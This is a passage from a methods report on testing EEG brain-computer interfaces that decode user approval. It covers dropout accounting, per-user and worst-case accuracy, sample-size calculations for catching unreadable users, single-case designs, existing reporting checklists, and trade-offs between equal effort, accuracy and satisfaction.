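| Finished the test | 60 |
| Had a reading accuracy of at least 70% | 54 |

The developer could truthfully say that the system works for 90% of participants (54 of 60). But among all 100 people invited, the share could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the 40 who left it would have worked for. Knowing why people left narrows the range. Someone who was busy that week is probably as readable as anyone else, while someone whose recording was too noisy probably isn't.

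A good test would therefore include these steps:

1. Count everyone approached and record why each person left. Peters and colleagues recommend the CONSORT flow diagram, which medical researchers use to show how many patients left a trial at each stage.
2. Report accuracy for each person, separately for approvals and complaints, and for the worst-read tenth. This takes plenty of readings. With only 20 per person, the worst tenth would average about 64% by bad luck alone, even if the system read everybody at 80%. To avoid this, the developer can use half of each person's readings to find the worst tenth and the other half to measure their accuracy.
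3. Test on people whose data played no part in training or in choosing settings, as in leave-one-subject-out testing. If the system needs calibration, report the results before and after it.
4. Ask people whether they like the adapted system. Each person should try the default version, their own version and one adapted to somebody else, without knowing which is which. If Jonas likes Mara's version as much as his own, the system hasn't learned anything useful about him. His ratings should come through a channel other than the decoder under test. Some participants in the studies that Peters and colleagues reviewed had no other reliable channel, and a developer should list such people's satisfaction as unknown instead of dropping them from the count.
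5. Record each person's time and effort, including fitting the cap, calibration, rest breaks and sessions that failed.
6. Include the people the system is supposed to help, and use healthy volunteers mainly to find faults early.

Existing guidelines cover parts of this. *Performance measurement for brain–computer or brain–machine interfaces* (Thompson, Quitadamo and colleagues, 2014) contains checklists agreed by a workshop of BCI researchers. They cover participants' demographics and medical conditions, the time each person spent, confidence intervals, and how often a BCI acts when the user isn't trying to control it. A decoder of approval needs a similar check, such as whether it reports dissatisfaction when the user is annoyed about something unrelated, like a phone call. The paper also discusses measuring satisfaction and mental workload, but its checklists have no item for excluded people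 or for the users whose signals are read least accurately.

The newest checklist for BCI studies, in Chio and Quiles-Cucarella's *An Integrated Dual Framework for the Design and Reporting* (2026), has 20 components, including recruitment and user characteristics. Two raters applied it to three papers and agreed on 51 of 60 yes-or-no answers, but Chio and Quiles-Cucarella acknowledge that they have no evidence yet that it improves studies. IEEE, an association of engineers, also proposes common rules in its *Draft Trial-Use Standard for Reporting Standards for in vivo Neural Interface Research*. *Consensus on the reporting and experimental design* (2020) provides a checklist for neurofeedback, and *The GREENBEAN checklist for reporting studies evaluating the effectiveness of EEG-based biomarkers* (Ewen and colleagues, 2025) provides one for medical markers based on EEG.

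### How many participants are enough?

If a share p of users are unreadable, a random sample of n people includes none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Unreadable users | Chance that 10 people include none | Chance that 30 people include none | Sample with a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 149 |

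Most BCI studies are at the small end of this range. The studies in *The Human Factors and Ergonomics of P300-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* averaged 10.7 participants, and the largest had 20. The largest study in *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* had 32. The studies in Peters and colleagues' review had a median of six disabled participants. If a tenth of users are unreadable, a group of six will include none of them 53% of the time.

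A developer can't learn much from one unreadable person, who may just have had a bad day. If a tenth of users are unreadable, a study needs 89 people to have a 95% chance of including at least five who are. Estimating the share of unreadable users takes even more people. If 3 people in 30 are unreadable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, and narrowing that range to about 5 points either side of 10% takes roughly 140 people.

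These numbers apply separately to each group the developer wants to know about. If 5% of users are disabled, a random sample of 140 would include only about seven disabled people. The developer would do better to recruit many more disabled people on purpose and report their results separately, so that the overall average still reflects the real mix of users.

### When there are only a few people to ask

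For rare conditions, recruiting even 30 participants may be impossible. In *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, Jovanovic, Yusuf and colleagues could identify only 80 people who had taken part in research with implanted BCIs, fewer than the 89 in the calculation above.

A single-case design gets more evidence from each person by comparing them with themselves. Suppose Jonas uses his adapted system for five sessions and the default for five others, in random order and without knowing which is which. There are 252 possible orders, so if the adaptation made no difference, the chance that he would rate all five adapted sessions above all five default ones is at most 1 in 252, or 0.4%. Such a result would be good evidence that the adaptation helps Jonas, but not that it helps anyone else. Mixing the sessions also matters in a disease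 like ALS, because if all the default sessions came first, his worsening condition could hide a real improvement.

Peters and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, partly because researchers can change the system during the experiment to suit the person. Of the 112 studies that Jovanovic and colleagues reviewed, 71 had a single participant, but a description of one person using one system isn't a single-case experiment, because it leaves out the comparison. A single-case experiment can't estimate how many people a system fails. Repeating it with several people who differ in age, severity and medication would at least show whether the benefit depends on one person's circumstances.

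### What should be equal?

Once a developer knows that the system reads Jonas less accurately than Mara, it could try to equalise several things, which can conflict. Suppose Jonas and Mara each give 20 verdicts a day, and each reading requires them to look at the picture for six seconds. Mara needs one reading per verdict, so she spends two minutes a day. Her accuracy is 80%, and she likes 85% of the results. Jonas has a weaker signal and more unusual tastes. The accuracies in the table are calculated for majority voting, assuming independent errors, but the shares of results he likes are made up.

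| Target | Readings per verdict for Jonas | His accuracy | His minutes a day | Results he likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effort as Mara | 1 | 60% | 2 | 60% |
| Accuracy of at least 70% | 7 | 71% | 14 | 69% |
| Same accuracy as Mara | 17 | 80% | 34 | 77% |
| Same satisfaction as Mara | 41 | 90% | 82 | 85% |

Asking Jonas and Mara for equal effort respects his time as much as hers and makes him less likely to tire and give up, but it leaves him with a system that misreads him four times in ten.

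Equal accuracy matters most when a system pools people's feedback, because otherwise an easily read minority can outvote a majority. It is also easy to measure, but a developer could achieve it by reading Mara's feedback less accurately, which wouldn't help Jonas.

Satisfaction is closest to the purpose of personalisation. It also takes into account that someone with unusual tastes needs more accurate readings than someone who would have liked the default. But people judge a system against their expectations. If Jonas has only had bad interfaces, he may be satisfied with a mediocre one, and the developer would have no reason to improve it.

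A guaranteed minimum avoids making Mara worse off and lets the developer make a promise that others can check. But someone has to choose the number, and a developer may stop improving the system once everyone is just above it. An average over the worst-off users, like the one in the PREC experiments, would still reward further improvement, but it doesn't guarantee any particular person a minimum.

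A minimum standard for every user seems the best place to start, as long as it limits effort as well as error. For example, a developer could promise that every user can reject a result within 30 seconds, with at least 95% accuracy, through at least one channel. Reading Jonas's EEG 41 times would fail on both time and accuracy. Giving him a switch would meet the standard without improving the EEG decoder.
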